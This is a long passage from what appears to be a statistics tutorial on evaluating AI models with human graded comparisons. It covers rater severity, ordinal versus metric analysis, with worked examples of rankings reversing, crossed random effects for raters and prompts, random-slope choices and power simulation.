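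Otani, Nakazawa and colleagues (2016), in *IRT-based Aggregation Model of Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons for Evaluating Machine Translations*, show that modelling each judge's discrimination can reduce the effect of random answers. Judges compared each system's translation with one from a fixed baseline system, and could prefer either or neither. The graded response model gave every judge a discrimination parameter, so judges whose answers had little to do with the systems' quality counted for less. When Otani and colleagues replaced the answers of half the judges with random ones in the Spanish–English data, the model's correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.93 to 0.81. Two methods without judge effects fell to 0.77 and 0.76, so the model's advantage was fairly small.

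Random answers are also the easiest kind of bad rating to handle. A judge who consistently applied a different standard, such as preferring literal translations to fluent ones, could also get a low discrimination estimate, and the model can't distinguish that judge from a careless one. The model also set the tie band per sentence rather than per judge, so it couldn't correct for judges who avoid choosing.

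### Links between raters and enough answers

These models need constraints, as comparisons need symmetric thresholds, because adding one logit to every object's quality and to every rater's severity changes none of the predictions. The analyst can fix the zero by making the severities sum to zero. Sunkavalli instead set the severity of the human scores to zero, so that each model's severity was relative to people. The discrimination parameters a also need a constraint, because doubling all of them and halving the whole quality scale leaves the predictions unchanged.

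A constraint can't make up for a design in which the raters don't overlap. If one group judges the first 50 responses and another group judges the next 50, low grades in the second half could mean harsher raters or worse responses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, with raters and responses overlapping across the whole study. *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, a page on rasch.org, suggests rotating the pairs of judges or giving everyone some of the same tasks. If neither is possible, researchers can assign the work at random and assume that every judge saw performances of about the same standard.

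The hate speech corpus used both kinds of link. Each worker judged 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went to four different batches. This connected all the workers in one network, even though most pairs of workers had few or no comments in common.

Comparisons also need links if the researcher wants to estimate each rater's leaning. In the study of assistants with memory, every rater judged responses to their own past queries. If a rater often preferred the responses that used memories, researchers could not determine with any model whether that rater liked such responses in general or had made queries that suited the use of memories.

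The number of answers per rater also limits these models. Kennedy and colleagues could estimate severities so reliably because each worker gave up to 260 answers, from ten questions on each of 26 comments. Unused grades are also a bigger problem when each rater has separate thresholds, because raters who skip different grades can have different numbers of thresholds. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the estimated qualities instead of the thresholds.

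Graded comparisons usually come with far fewer answers per person. On a five-grade scale with symmetric thresholds, fully describing one rater takes five numbers: two thresholds, a discrimination, a side bias and a leaning. Each of the six invented raters gave only four answers. Random effects or priors make the fit possible by pulling each rater's estimates towards the average, most strongly for raters who gave the fewest answers. The estimates for R1 to R6 would therefore all be close to the average.

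## Does treating the grades as numbers give wrong answers?

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) argues that metric methods, which treat the grades as evenly spaced numbers, can lead to wrong conclusions. Liddell and Kruschke searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, and found that every article with ordinal data had used a metric method. They then showed that such a method can find a difference between groups whose latent means are equal (a false alarm), miss a real difference, or put two groups in the wrong order. Averaging several ordinal answers doesn't fix these errors, and researchers can't reliably detect them from the metric results alone.

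### Star ratings of films

Their best-known example uses star ratings of films. *Ordinal Data Analysis*, a notebook that refits their model to 36 films, lists the rating counts for a few of them. *The Infiltrator* averaged 4.14 stars and *Miss Sloane* averaged 4.07, but opinions of *Miss Sloane* were much more divided. It got five stars from 66% of raters and one star from 15%, compared with 48% and 4% for *The Infiltrator*.

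The ordinal model gives each film its own mean and standard deviation on the latent scale, with the same thresholds for every film. The outer thresholds are set at 1.5 and 4.5 by convention, and the inner two are estimated at 2.25 and 3.09, so four stars covers almost twice as much of the scale as two stars. The latent mean is about 4.4 for *The Infiltrator* and about 6.5 for *Miss Sloane*. *Miss Sloane* has a much higher latent mean despite its lower average rating because its normal curve must be very wide and centred far to the right to put 66% of its area above 4.5 and 15% below 1.5.

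The gap between those two averages is small enough that it could be due to chance. *Ordinal Models*, a set of slides on Matti Vuorre's website, uses the same data to show a pair of films for which both analyses give significant results, but in opposite directions. A t-test puts one film ahead by 0.14 standard deviations, while an ordinal model that allows each film its own spread puts it behind by 0.20. Vuorre admits to cherry-picking the pair and says that nobody knows how often such conflicts occur.

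In the blog post *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), Kruschke gave the metric analysis the same Bayesian structure as the ordinal one and reached the same conclusions as before, so Bayesian fitting doesn't explain the conflict between the two.

### A reversal step by step

Suppose that raters compare two new models, A and B, with the same old model on a scale from −2 to +2, and that the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Preferences for A have a latent mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5. Preferences for B have a latent mean of 1.2 and a spread of 2. An answer starts at −2 and gains one grade for every threshold that the preference exceeds, so

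mean grade = −2 + Σ Φ((μ − τₖ) / σ),

where μ is the latent mean, σ is the spread and the sum runs over the four thresholds. For A the four terms are 1.000, 0.999, 0.841 and 0.159, which gives a mean grade of 1.00. For B they are 0.911, 0.802, 0.637 and 0.440, which gives 0.79. With 400 independent answers about each model, a t-test would declare A significantly better about 80% of the time, although B has the higher latent mean.

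| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0% | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| B | 8.9% | 10.9% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 44.0% |

Many raters prefer B by far more than the top threshold requires, but the highest grade they can give is +2 ("much better"), which lowers B's average grade. If B's spread stays at 2, changing its latent mean also produces the other two errors.

| B's latent mean | B's mean grade | Comparison with A (latent mean 1.00, mean grade 1.00) |
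|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.67 | False alarm: A looks better, but the latent means are equal |
| 1.20 | 0.79 | Reversal: A looks better, but B has the higher latent mean |
| 1.56 | 1.00 | Miss: the models look equal, but B has the higher latent mean |

Treating the grades as numbers is much safer in a single head-to-head comparison. If the thresholds are symmetric and the latent preferences follow a normal curve, a latent mean of zero makes +2 as likely as −2 and +1 as likely as −1, so the mean grade is zero whatever the spread. The mean grade also rises whenever the latent mean rises. So in the invented study, which compares one new model with one old one, only chance or a skewed latent distribution could give the mean grade the wrong sign. Reversals become a risk when researchers compare two mean grades, such as those for two new models or for coding and general prompts.

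### The case for the mean grade

Schnuerch and colleagues cite Norman's 2010 article as a defence of t-tests for this kind of data. Norman objects to reviewers who reject t-tests, ANOVA and correlations because the sample is small, the data aren't normal or the answers are ordinal. He argues that studies going back to the 1930s have consistently found these methods robust when their assumptions fail. In Tsandilas and Casiez's simulations of ordinal scales, the plain ANOVA's false positive rate stayed close to 5%, which fits this view.

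*The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* also defends metric methods using simulations. The methods had only modestly less power with rating scales than with continuous data, and the paper suggests samples about 25% larger to make up for it. This loss isn't a reason to prefer ordinal models, because they have to work with the same coarse answers.

Norman and his critics can both be right, because they mean different things by "false positive". A typical robustness study draws both groups from the same distribution, and the t-test then rejects about 5% of the time. In Liddell and Kruschke's false positive, the two groups have equal latent means but unequal spreads. The groups' mean grades differ, like the 1.00 and 0.67 in the table, and the t-test correctly detects that difference.

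The answer depends largely on the estimand. If a company has decided that "much better" is worth exactly twice as much as "slightly better", the mean grade measures what the company cares about, and A is the better model. Lumley writes on notstatschat that researchers can estimate a difference in means without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions, and that even quite badly wrong models for means tend to estimate some sort of average difference reasonably well.

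Few researchers seem to make that decision deliberately, though. *Latent-variable modeling of ordinal outcomes in language data analysis* (Sönning, Krug and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 149 linguistics articles with ordinal outcomes. About three quarters of the analyses turned the categories into numbers, and all but one of those spaced the numbers equally. Syiem and Velloso also point out that much of the dispute concerns scales that add up several questions. They say researchers largely agree that answers to a single question shouldn't go into a metric model. A graded comparison is a single question, so that advice applies to it.

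### The latent scale is also an assumption

Calling A's lead an error assumes that the latent mean is the right measure of which model is better. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that ordinary ordinal models can't settle such questions. They show that an ordinal probit model can't establish that one group of people is happier on average than another unless both groups have exactly the same spread. If the spreads differ, an exponential stretch of the latent scale can reverse the ranking.

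Suppose we replace each latent preference x in the example with −e^(−x/2), which keeps the order but spreads out the low end. A's mean becomes −0.63 and B's becomes −0.90, so A is now ahead. If we transform the thresholds the same way, every grade keeps its probability, so the new scale fits the data as well as the original.

Graded comparisons rule out some transformations, including this one, because swapping the two responses should only reverse the sign of a preference. But we could still take the square root of each preference's strength and keep its sign, so that 4 becomes 2 and −4 becomes −2. A's mean is then about 0.95 and B's about 0.71. B's original lead depends on treating an extremely strong preference as worth several mild ones, and the grades contain no evidence for that.

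The ranking can change when the grades are rescored because neither model is ahead at every cut-point. Raters prefer A to the old model in 84% of answers and B in 64%, but they call A "much better" in only 16% and B in 44%. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) likewise show that a reversal requires a variable to have different effects at different points of the happiness distribution, and they derive a simple test for whether one is possible. With two AI models, a researcher can start by checking whether one is ahead at every cut-point. If so, rescoring the grades cannot reverse the ranking.

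*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) reviews published work in which a non-linear rescaling of people's answers changed the sign of regression results. It also reviews some evidence that answers rise almost linearly with the feeling they report. If the same is true of preferences, extreme rescalings are implausible and the mean grade is a fair guide to the mean of the underlying preference, except near the ends of the scale.

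An ordinal model wouldn't necessarily put B ahead either. The usual version assumes the same spread for everything it compares, and with freely estimated thresholds it would put A and B almost exactly level. To recover B's lead, the analyst has to let the spreads differ, which is when Bond and Lang's objection applies.

### Howcroft and Rieser's power simulation

Another argument for ordinal models is that they need fewer answers to detect a real difference. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested this using six datasets of human ratings of machine-written texts, such as summaries, chat replies and restaurant descriptions. Raters had scored single texts on five- or six-point scales for qualities such as fluency or how typical they seemed. Howcroft and Rieser fitted an ordinal probit model to each dataset and used the estimated thresholds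 and variances to simulate new studies.

Howcroft and Rieser simulated studies that each compared two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. Each rater judged 25 items. The true difference between the systems was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the distance between neighbouring thresholds, and variation between raters and between items was low, average or high. They ran 100 experiments for every combination of these settings, 7,200 in all, and fitted both a linear and an ordinal mixed model to the same data.

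The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the linear model in every setting. With 50 items, it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest for small differences and high variance, and almost disappeared in extra simulations with extremely low variance.

Small differences between systems are common. Howcroft and Rieser estimated 12 differences between real systems, and nine were below 0.46 on the latent scale, which is about three quarters of the distance between thresholds. Unless the variance was low, a study with 100 items and three ratings per text would have to use the ordinal model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

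The advantage may not be so large in practice, for two reasons. First, Howcroft and Rieser simulated the answers from an ordinal probit model, so the ordinal analysis had exactly the right form. They chose this model because an earlier power study had simulated its ratings from a linear model, which doesn't produce ordinal ratings. Second, every simulated rater used the same thresholds, which real raters may not. The results therefore show how much an ordinal model gains when its assumptions hold, but Howcroft and Rieser didn't test what happens when those assumptions fail.

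The second reason is that they reported no false positive rates. Measuring those requires simulations with no true difference, and the smallest difference they simulated was a quarter of a threshold gap. A test that rejects the null hypothesis too easily will look powerful. *Resampling NANCOVA* (2024), which compares tests on simulated ordinal data, excludes from its power comparisons any test that exceeds its permitted false positive rate.

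The two programs calculate p-values differently. The linear model's p-values allow for the limited sample size, while the ordinal package compares its estimate with a normal distribution, as if the sample were very large. With 50 items per system and three ratings per text, the 300 ratings come from only 12 raters. If differences between raters cause most of the uncertainty, the usual cut-off of 1.96 would give false positives nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

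That leniency probably can't explain the whole gap. If the linear model has 50% power with 100 items and 24 raters, halving both would reduce its power to about 26%, and the more lenient cut-off would raise it to only about 33%.

Uneven spacing doesn't seem to explain the rest. When answers are independent and the difference is small, the efficiency of equally spaced scores is their squared correlation with the best possible scores under the probit model. If the five grades get 2%, 14%, 34%, 34% and 16% of the answers, as in the first worked example of an ordinal model, equal spacing loses about 0.1% of the efficiency. The distribution for *Priceless*, another of the films, was much more lopsided, at 9%, 3%, 3%, 8% and 77%, but the loss is still only about 7%, so a study would need 108 answers instead of 100.

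Strong rater and item effects could increase that loss, but they seem unlikely to double the sample needed. Part of Howcroft and Rieser's result may therefore come from how the programs estimate variances and p-values. Someone could check this by rerunning their published code with a true difference of zero and then comparing power at equal false positive rates.

### Agreement in a real dataset

Sönning and colleagues also compared the two approaches on real graded comparisons. They asked 500 speakers of Maltese English about 63 pairs of expressions, such as "package" and "parcel". Speakers could say that they always used the British expression, preferred it, had no preference, preferred the American expression, or always used the American expression. The researchers scored these answers from +2 to −2 and fitted a linear mixed model to the scores. They also fitted an ordinal mixed model with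 symmetric thresholds to the same data.

The two models gave almost the same average preference for each pair (correlation 0.99), even though the grades seem to have been far from equally spaced. In an ordinal fit to three of the pairs, "no preference" covered about two and a half times as much of the latent scale as a mild preference did. However, a high correlation is easy to get across 63 very different pairs, and the two models could still differ on how two pairs with similar averages compare.

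The ordinal and linear models' estimates of change over time matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.90. Sönning and colleagues estimated how preferences differed between speakers born in 1950 and in 2000. For expressions that nearly everyone used in the British form, the ordinal model gave steeper declines because the linear model's estimates were already close to the top of the scale and had little room to vary.

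### When the choice matters

Answers piled up at one end cause the same problem in comparisons of AI models. Suppose the spread is 1, the thresholds are the same as before, and an update raises a model's latent advantage by 0.5 on every kind of prompt. On prompts where the model had been level with its rival, its mean grade rises from 0 to 0.48. On prompts where its latent advantage was already 2, its mean grade rises only from 1.62 to 1.82. A linear analysis would show a smaller gain on the second kind of prompt, while an ordinal model would show equal gains. Liddell and Kruschke found false alarms and reversals in interactions of this kind too.

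Unequal spreads are harder to deal with, because an ordinal regression can describe them but can't be used to determine which AI model is better. They are likely when one new AI model makes safe, modest improvements and another delights some raters and annoys others. A researcher should then report the share of answers in each grade instead of relying on one average.

The number of grades matters too. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) recommends ordinal regression in many cases with only a few response levels, though it accepts linear regression for finding variables with clear effects. Models A and B show how a short scale can make a reversal worse. If raters can only choose a winner or call a tie, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, A's mean grade is 0.84 and B's is 0.44. B would then need a latent mean of about 2.9 to match A's mean grade, compared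 with 1.56 on the five-grade scale. Adding two stronger grades at each end of the five-grade scale, with thresholds at ±2.5 and ±3.5, raises B's mean grade to 1.13, above A's 1.00. This removes the reversal, as long as raters can use the extra grades consistently.

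## Must a result hold for new prompts as well as new raters?

The test on the six rater means in the invented study gave a p-value of about 0.03, but only for new raters judging the same four prompts. A researcher who cares about other prompts can run the same t-test on the prompt means, which are 1.50, 1.00, 0.67 and −1.00. Their average is again 0.542 and their standard deviation is 1.083, so the standard error is 1.083 / √4 = 0.542 and

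t = 0.542 / 0.542 = 1.00, with 3 degrees of freedom,

which gives a p-value of about 0.39. So the same 24 grades are fairly good evidence that other raters would prefer the new model on these prompts, and almost no evidence about how it would do on different ones.

### A standard error for new raters and new prompts

The test on prompt means holds the six raters fixed, just as the test on rater means holds the prompts fixed. To let both vary, we can write each grade as

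grade = β + uᵣ + wᵢ + eᵣᵢ,

where β, uᵣ and wᵢ are the average advantage, the rater's leaning and the prompt's effect, as in the ordinal mixed model, and eᵣᵢ is whatever is left over. Using the raw grades keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. With n raters who all judge the same m prompts, the overall mean averages n leanings, m prompt effects and nm leftovers. If all of these are independent, their variances add:

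SE² = σᵤ²/n + σ_w²/m + σₑ²/(nm).

In the invented data, the leftover variance σₑ² is 0.208. The variance of the rater means is 0.185, which includes a quarter of σₑ² because each mean averages four answers. Subtracting that quarter gives σᵤ² = 0.133. The variance of the prompt means is 1.174, and subtracting a sixth of σₑ² gives σ_w² = 1.139. Then

SE² = 0.133/6 + 1.139/4 + 0.208/24 = 0.022 + 0.285 + 0.009 = 0.316,

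so the standard error is 0.56. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to 2.2, which is beyond the top of the scale. About 90% of the squared standard error comes from having only four prompts.

| Claim | Sources of chance variation | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New raters, same four prompts | Raters, leftover | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Same six raters, new prompts | Prompts, leftover | 0.54 | 0.39 |
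| New raters and new prompts | Raters, prompts, leftover | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Each p-value is for a different claim, so they don't conflict. The middle row would suit a company that always uses the same panel of experts.

Real items may vary less than these prompts do. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to rate 200 conversations about films on 18 five-point questions. Differences between conversations accounted for 12% to 30% of the variance in single ratings, depending on the question, compared with 77% for prompts in the invented grades. (A simpler model without rater effects put the conversations' share at zero for 17 of the 18 questions, which looks like a fitting failure, since both models estimate the same share when raters get conversations at random.) The workers rated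 one conversation at a time, so the study's figures describe differences in quality. A model's lead could vary more or less than that from prompt to prompt. Even a small share matters when there are few prompts. With 100 raters, 20 prompts and equal prompt and rater variances, the prompt term is five times as large as the rater term.

### From words to faces to prompts

Psychologists have argued about this since 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised researchers for treating language as a fixed effect. Barr, Levy and colleagues retell his argument in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013). Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise one type of word faster than another, and shows everyone the same few words of each type. Words vary, as people do, so if the analysis treats only the participants as a sample, a few unusually easy words can make their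 whole type seem faster to recognise.

Clark proposed a statistic called min-F′, which combines a test on participant means with a test on item means. If F₁ and F₂ are the two test statistics (here, the squares of the t-values), then

min-F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

For the invented study, min-F′ is 9.49 × 1.00 / 10.49 = 0.90, equivalent to a t of 0.95. The crossed standard error gives a t of 0.96. Min-F′ is slightly lower because it in effect adds the squared standard errors of the two tests, which counts the leftover variance twice. This is probably partly why Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found min-F′ very conservative when items or people varied little.

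Many psycholinguists used a looser rule, accepting a result if the participant test and the item test were each significant. But a result can pass both tests and still fail the combined test, min-F′. If both give t = 2.2 in a large study, each p-value is about 0.03, while min-F′ is 2.42, equivalent to a t of 1.56 and a p-value of about 0.12. Barr and colleagues found that the looser rule produced more false positives the more the effect varied across people and items. Using only one of the tests can be much worse, with false positive rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases of Forster and Dickinson's simulations.

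Social psychologists were slower to respond. Wells and Windschitl (1999) urged them to use several examples of each kind of stimulus. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complained that researchers still seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, and proposed mixed models with random effects for both people and stimuli. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), describes a typical study in which a researcher shows participants photographs of people from two racial groups, averages each participant's responses to each group, and runs a t-test on the averages. The result may not hold with other faces, and Judd and colleagues believe that this kind of analysis led to many failed replications.

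The problem is specific to crossed designs. If every rater judges m prompts that nobody else sees, the variance of one rater's mean is

σᵤ² + σ_w²/m + σₑ²/m,

so the spread of the rater means already reflects differences between prompts. The t-test on rater means then covers new prompts as well. The study of assistants with memory had this structure, because each person judged responses to their own past queries. An average per rater would have been enough there, even for a claim about other queries from similar users.

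### The case for treating prompts as fixed

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected to how psychologists had applied Clark's remedy. In their view, the participant test is enough if researchers carefully match the materials in the two conditions, or rotate them so that each item appears in both. This stops one condition from getting the easier words by accident.

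Graded comparisons are perfectly matched, since both models answer the same prompt and a hard prompt handicaps both. But the new model's lead can still vary from prompt to prompt, and the new model still did badly on prompt 4. In Judd and colleagues' terms, matching removes the variance in how highly people rate each target but leaves the variance in how much the two conditions differ from target to target. In a direct comparison, σ_w² consists entirely of this second kind of variance.

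A better defence of treating prompts as fixed is that some studies aren't meant to generalise beyond the prompts they use. A developer might run the same 200 prompts before every release and only want to know whether the new version does better on them. Adding σ_w²/m to the squared standard error would then reduce power for the sake of generalising to new prompts, which the developer doesn't need. But the resulting claim is narrower. As Wolsiefer notes in work on implicit measures of attitudes, results from an analysis with fixed stimuli extend to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli.

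There are also cases in between. If the m prompts are a random sample from a fixed benchmark of M prompts, and the claim is about that benchmark, the prompt term becomes

(σ_w²/m)(1 − m/M).

When the study uses the whole benchmark, this is zero and the test reduces to the one on rater means. When M is very large, it is the full prompt term. If the four invented prompts were a random half of an eight-prompt benchmark, the standard error would be 0.42.

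The fixed-benchmark defence is sound as long as the paper's conclusion is as narrow as its analysis. "Raters prefer the new model" is broader, and most readers would take it to cover prompts in general. A paper that uses the test on rater means should therefore name the benchmark in the sentence that reports the result.

Hand-picked prompts are a problem whether or not the analysis includes a random effect for prompts. A random effect treats the prompts as draws from a population. If a red team (people hired to make a model misbehave) wrote all of them, that population is the prompts this team might write, and no standard error can make them a sample of what users send. Including the random effect still seems better than leaving it out, because it at least accounts for the possibility that the same team could have written different prompts.

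A model that treats prompts as random still gives an estimate for each prompt. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2023), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, use each item's random effect to estimate where that item lies on the latent scale. The model pulls these estimates towards the average, but with six raters in close agreement the pull is slight. In the linear version, prompt 4's estimate moves only from −1.00 to −0.95.

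### How many random slopes?

*Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, describes including all possible random intercepts as uncontroversial. When a positive grade always favours the new model, the invented study needs only random intercepts for raters and prompts. Random slopes matter when researchers ask what changes a preference, such as whether the new model's lead is larger for coding prompts or whether raters favour longer responses.

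Barr and colleagues argue for random slopes with an example in which seven imaginary cats try two recipes. The cats differ in how much they prefer one recipe to the other, so anyone who claims that cats in general prefer the second recipe has to show that the average preference is large compared with those differences.

Barr and colleagues therefore recommend the "maximal model", which includes every random slope that the design allows. If each rater judges both coding and general prompts, the effect of prompt type can differ between raters, so the model needs a by-rater slope for prompt type. It doesn't need a by-prompt slope for prompt type, because each prompt has only one type. When each rater judges each prompt once, the model can't include a separate term for a rater's particular reaction to a prompt, because that reaction can't be separated from noise. Barr (2013) explains this for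 slopes in general in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, argue that the maximal model needlessly reduces statistical power. They simulated studies in which 50 people responded to 20 items in two conditions, giving 2,000 response times per study. The true difference between conditions was either 25 milliseconds or zero. When that difference was the same for every person and item, so that no random slopes were needed, the results over 10,000 simulated studies were as follows.

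| Random effects in the model | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts, slopes and their correlations (maximal) | 3.0% | 36.4% |
| Intercepts and slopes | 3.3% | 37.7% |
| Intercepts, slopes for items only | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Intercepts, slopes for people only | 4.2% | 42.7% |
| Intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |

The maximal model lost a fifth of the power. According to Matuschek and colleagues, Barr and colleagues found a similar loss in their own simulations and considered it negligible.

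Most of the lost power seems to come from the maximal model being stricter than intended. Single-response noise has a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 300² / 1,000) = 13.4 milliseconds. An exact test with that standard error and a false positive rate of 3.0% would have about 38% power, close to what the maximal model achieved. Better-calibrated p-values could therefore recover much of the lost power without removing any slopes.

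Leaving out slopes that do exist is more costly. Suppose the difference between conditions has a standard deviation of 120 milliseconds across people and also across items, the largest values in the simulations. The true standard error is then

√(13.4² + 120²/50 + 120²/20) = 34.5,

but a model with only intercepts would report about 14. It would find a difference that doesn't exist more than 40% of the time. With standard deviations of 40, the rate would still be about 12%.

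Matuschek and colleagues start with the maximal model and remove terms one at a time until a likelihood-ratio test, with a lenient cut-off of 0.2, indicates that the fit has become worse. They don't recommend always using intercepts alone. In their simulations, this stepwise procedure had more power than the maximal model when the slopes had standard deviations below about 40, and its false positive rate was never much above the maximal model's highest. With 30 people and 10 items, the gain extended to standard deviations of about 90. But they discarded every simulated dataset in which any of the models failed to converge, so the results don't cover convergence failure, the most common reason researchers have to simplify.

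They also say they don't want to replace one dogma with another, and ask researchers to publish their data and code so that others can try different random effects, which seems sensible. Luo and Li, in *A Comparison of Methods for Specifying Optimal Random Effects Structures*, later found that the maximal model and two step-by-step searches all worked well for variables that change within a cluster, for example across one rater's answers. A team can preregister any of these. For *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants in many laboratories, the researchers began with a maximal structure for the infants and removed terms until the model converged, starting with the theoretically less important ones.

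### What to drop: citations in preference data

The same compromises appear in recent work on preference data. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studies how citations affect which of two answers to a scientific question people prefer. In its larger dataset, SciArena, 102 researchers judged answers from 23 language models, giving 12,249 comparisons with a clear winner. A mixed logistic regression predicted the winner from differences between the two answers in length, content, and the number, age and diversity of their citations. Diversity means how evenly an answer spreads its citations over sources.

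Hou and colleagues began with a maximal structure in which the effects of all five differences could vary by pair of models, by subject and by type of question. They removed terms until the fit was no longer singular, then removed more using AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. For one parameter, AIC is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test with a cut-off of about 0.16, so using it removes terms slightly more readily than Matuschek and colleagues' rule. They repeated the procedure for four language models that judged the same answers, and each of the five analyses ended with a different set of random effects.

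People preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.5), while a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.6 points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3).

The simplified model for human votes no longer lets the effect of diversity vary between subjects, or the effect of citation count vary between pairs of models. If those effects do vary, the intervals are too narrow. The model also never included random effects for individual researchers or questions. Suppose the votes came evenly from the 102 researchers, and their individual preferences for diverse citations had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The p-value for diversity would then rise from 0.043 to just above 0.05. The result for citation count would stay significant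 unless researchers' preferences about citation count had a standard deviation of more than about 16 points.

The smaller dataset, ResearchQA, has only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two language models. Hou and colleagues included only one random effect, an intercept for each of eight scientific fields, and they removed it for the language-model judges. Each of these judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, giving 338 judgments of 169 pairs, which were analyzed with an ordinary regression as if they were independent. If a judge always picked the same answer in both orders, the correct standard errors would be larger by a factor of √2. Two of the judges, Llama and Gemma, showed significant preferences for diverse citations, and both results would remain significant after that correction.

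## How many raters and how many prompts are enough?

A researcher who wants a result to hold for new raters and new prompts can use the crossed standard error to plan the study. If n raters all judge the same m prompts,

SE² = σᵤ²/n + σ_w²/m + σₑ²/(nm).

In the invented study, the variance was 0.133 for raters (σᵤ²), 1.139 for prompts (σ_w²) and 0.208 for the residual (σₑ²). Adding raters does not reduce the prompt term, and adding prompts does not reduce the rater term, so adding only one of them eventually stops helping.

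The table shows how quickly that happens with these variances.

| Raters | Prompts | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 0.56 |
| 600 | 4 | 2,400 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 150 | 2,400 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 400 | 2,400 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 0.26 |

Increasing the number of raters from six to 600 barely reduces the standard error. Even with unlimited raters, a study with four prompts like these would detect a true advantage of 0.5 only about 10% of the time. Adding prompts also has diminishing returns. Two raters who judge 1,200 prompts give a less precise estimate than 16 who judge 150, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only two raters. For a fixed number of answers, the best ratio of raters to prompts is σᵤ²/σ_w², which here is about one rater for every nine prompts.

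Raters don't have to share prompts, though. If every rater does the same amount of work and every prompt gets the same number of answers, the last term becomes σₑ² divided by the total number of answers, and the other two terms don't change. Suppose 600 raters each judge four prompts that nobody else sees. They still give 2,400 answers, but these now cover 2,400 prompts, and the standard error falls to 0.03. Sharing prompts is useful for measuring agreement or correcting for severity, and it may be unavoidable when prompts are expensive to write. If the researcher only wants the overall average, sharing prompts makes the estimate less precise for the same number of answers.

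"Three ratings per item" is an incomplete description of a study, because the ratings could come from the same three people throughout or from several hundred, and σᵤ²/n would be very different in the two cases.

### Human evaluations with too little power

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. The review found 117 comparisons in 41 papers that used Likert-type ratings. Of these, 69% tested 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. The papers didn't report the number of workers for 28% of the comparisons.

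To estimate what such studies could detect, they fitted mixed models to several large datasets after rescaling all ratings to a 0–1 scale. In their "high variance" setting, which was typical of most of the datasets, the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of 0.11 across workers and 0.14 across items, and single ratings had a residual standard deviation of 0.26. They then simulated studies in which every worker rated every item. With three workers and 100 items, power was too low unless the true difference was at least 0.2, or 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale.

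The crossed formula gives much the same answer once the leftover variance is doubled to allow for comparing two separate ratings. For a true difference of 0.1, three workers and 100 items give about 31% power. Ten times as many items would raise that to only 35%, while ten workers on the original 100 items would raise it to 72%. Unlike the invented study, which had too few prompts, this one has too few workers.

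Even those figures are too optimistic for three workers, because Card and colleagues used the large-sample cut-off of 1.96. When nearly all the uncertainty comes from three people, a two-sided test with that cut-off can give false positives up to 19% of the time.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In Card and colleagues' opening example, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system, and a study of 25 people finds a significant difference only about 30% of the time. In a study of that size, the better system needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for its lead to be significant. Every study that correctly identifies the preferred system would therefore overstate the 65% preference.

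### A power simulation, step by step

The formula is enough for a mean grade in a balanced design. For an ordinal model, an uneven design or a complicated test, Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which means generating many fake studies from stated assumptions, running the planned test on each and counting how often it detects the assumed effect. For graded comparisons, the simulation could follow these steps.

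1. Run a pilot in which raters and prompts overlap. With 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between prompts runs from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate, which is much narrower than with four.
2. Fit the planned model to the pilot, for example an ordinal mixed model with symmetric thresholds. Record the thresholds and the standard deviations for raters and prompts.
3. Choose the smallest advantage that would change a decision.
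4. Simulate a study. Draw a leaning for each rater, an effect for each prompt and fresh noise for each answer. Add these to the advantage, and use the thresholds to turn each total into a grade. Keep only the pairs of raters and prompts that the real study will use.
5. Run the planned test, including whatever the plan says to do if the model doesn't converge.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of studies with a significant result in the right direction is the power.
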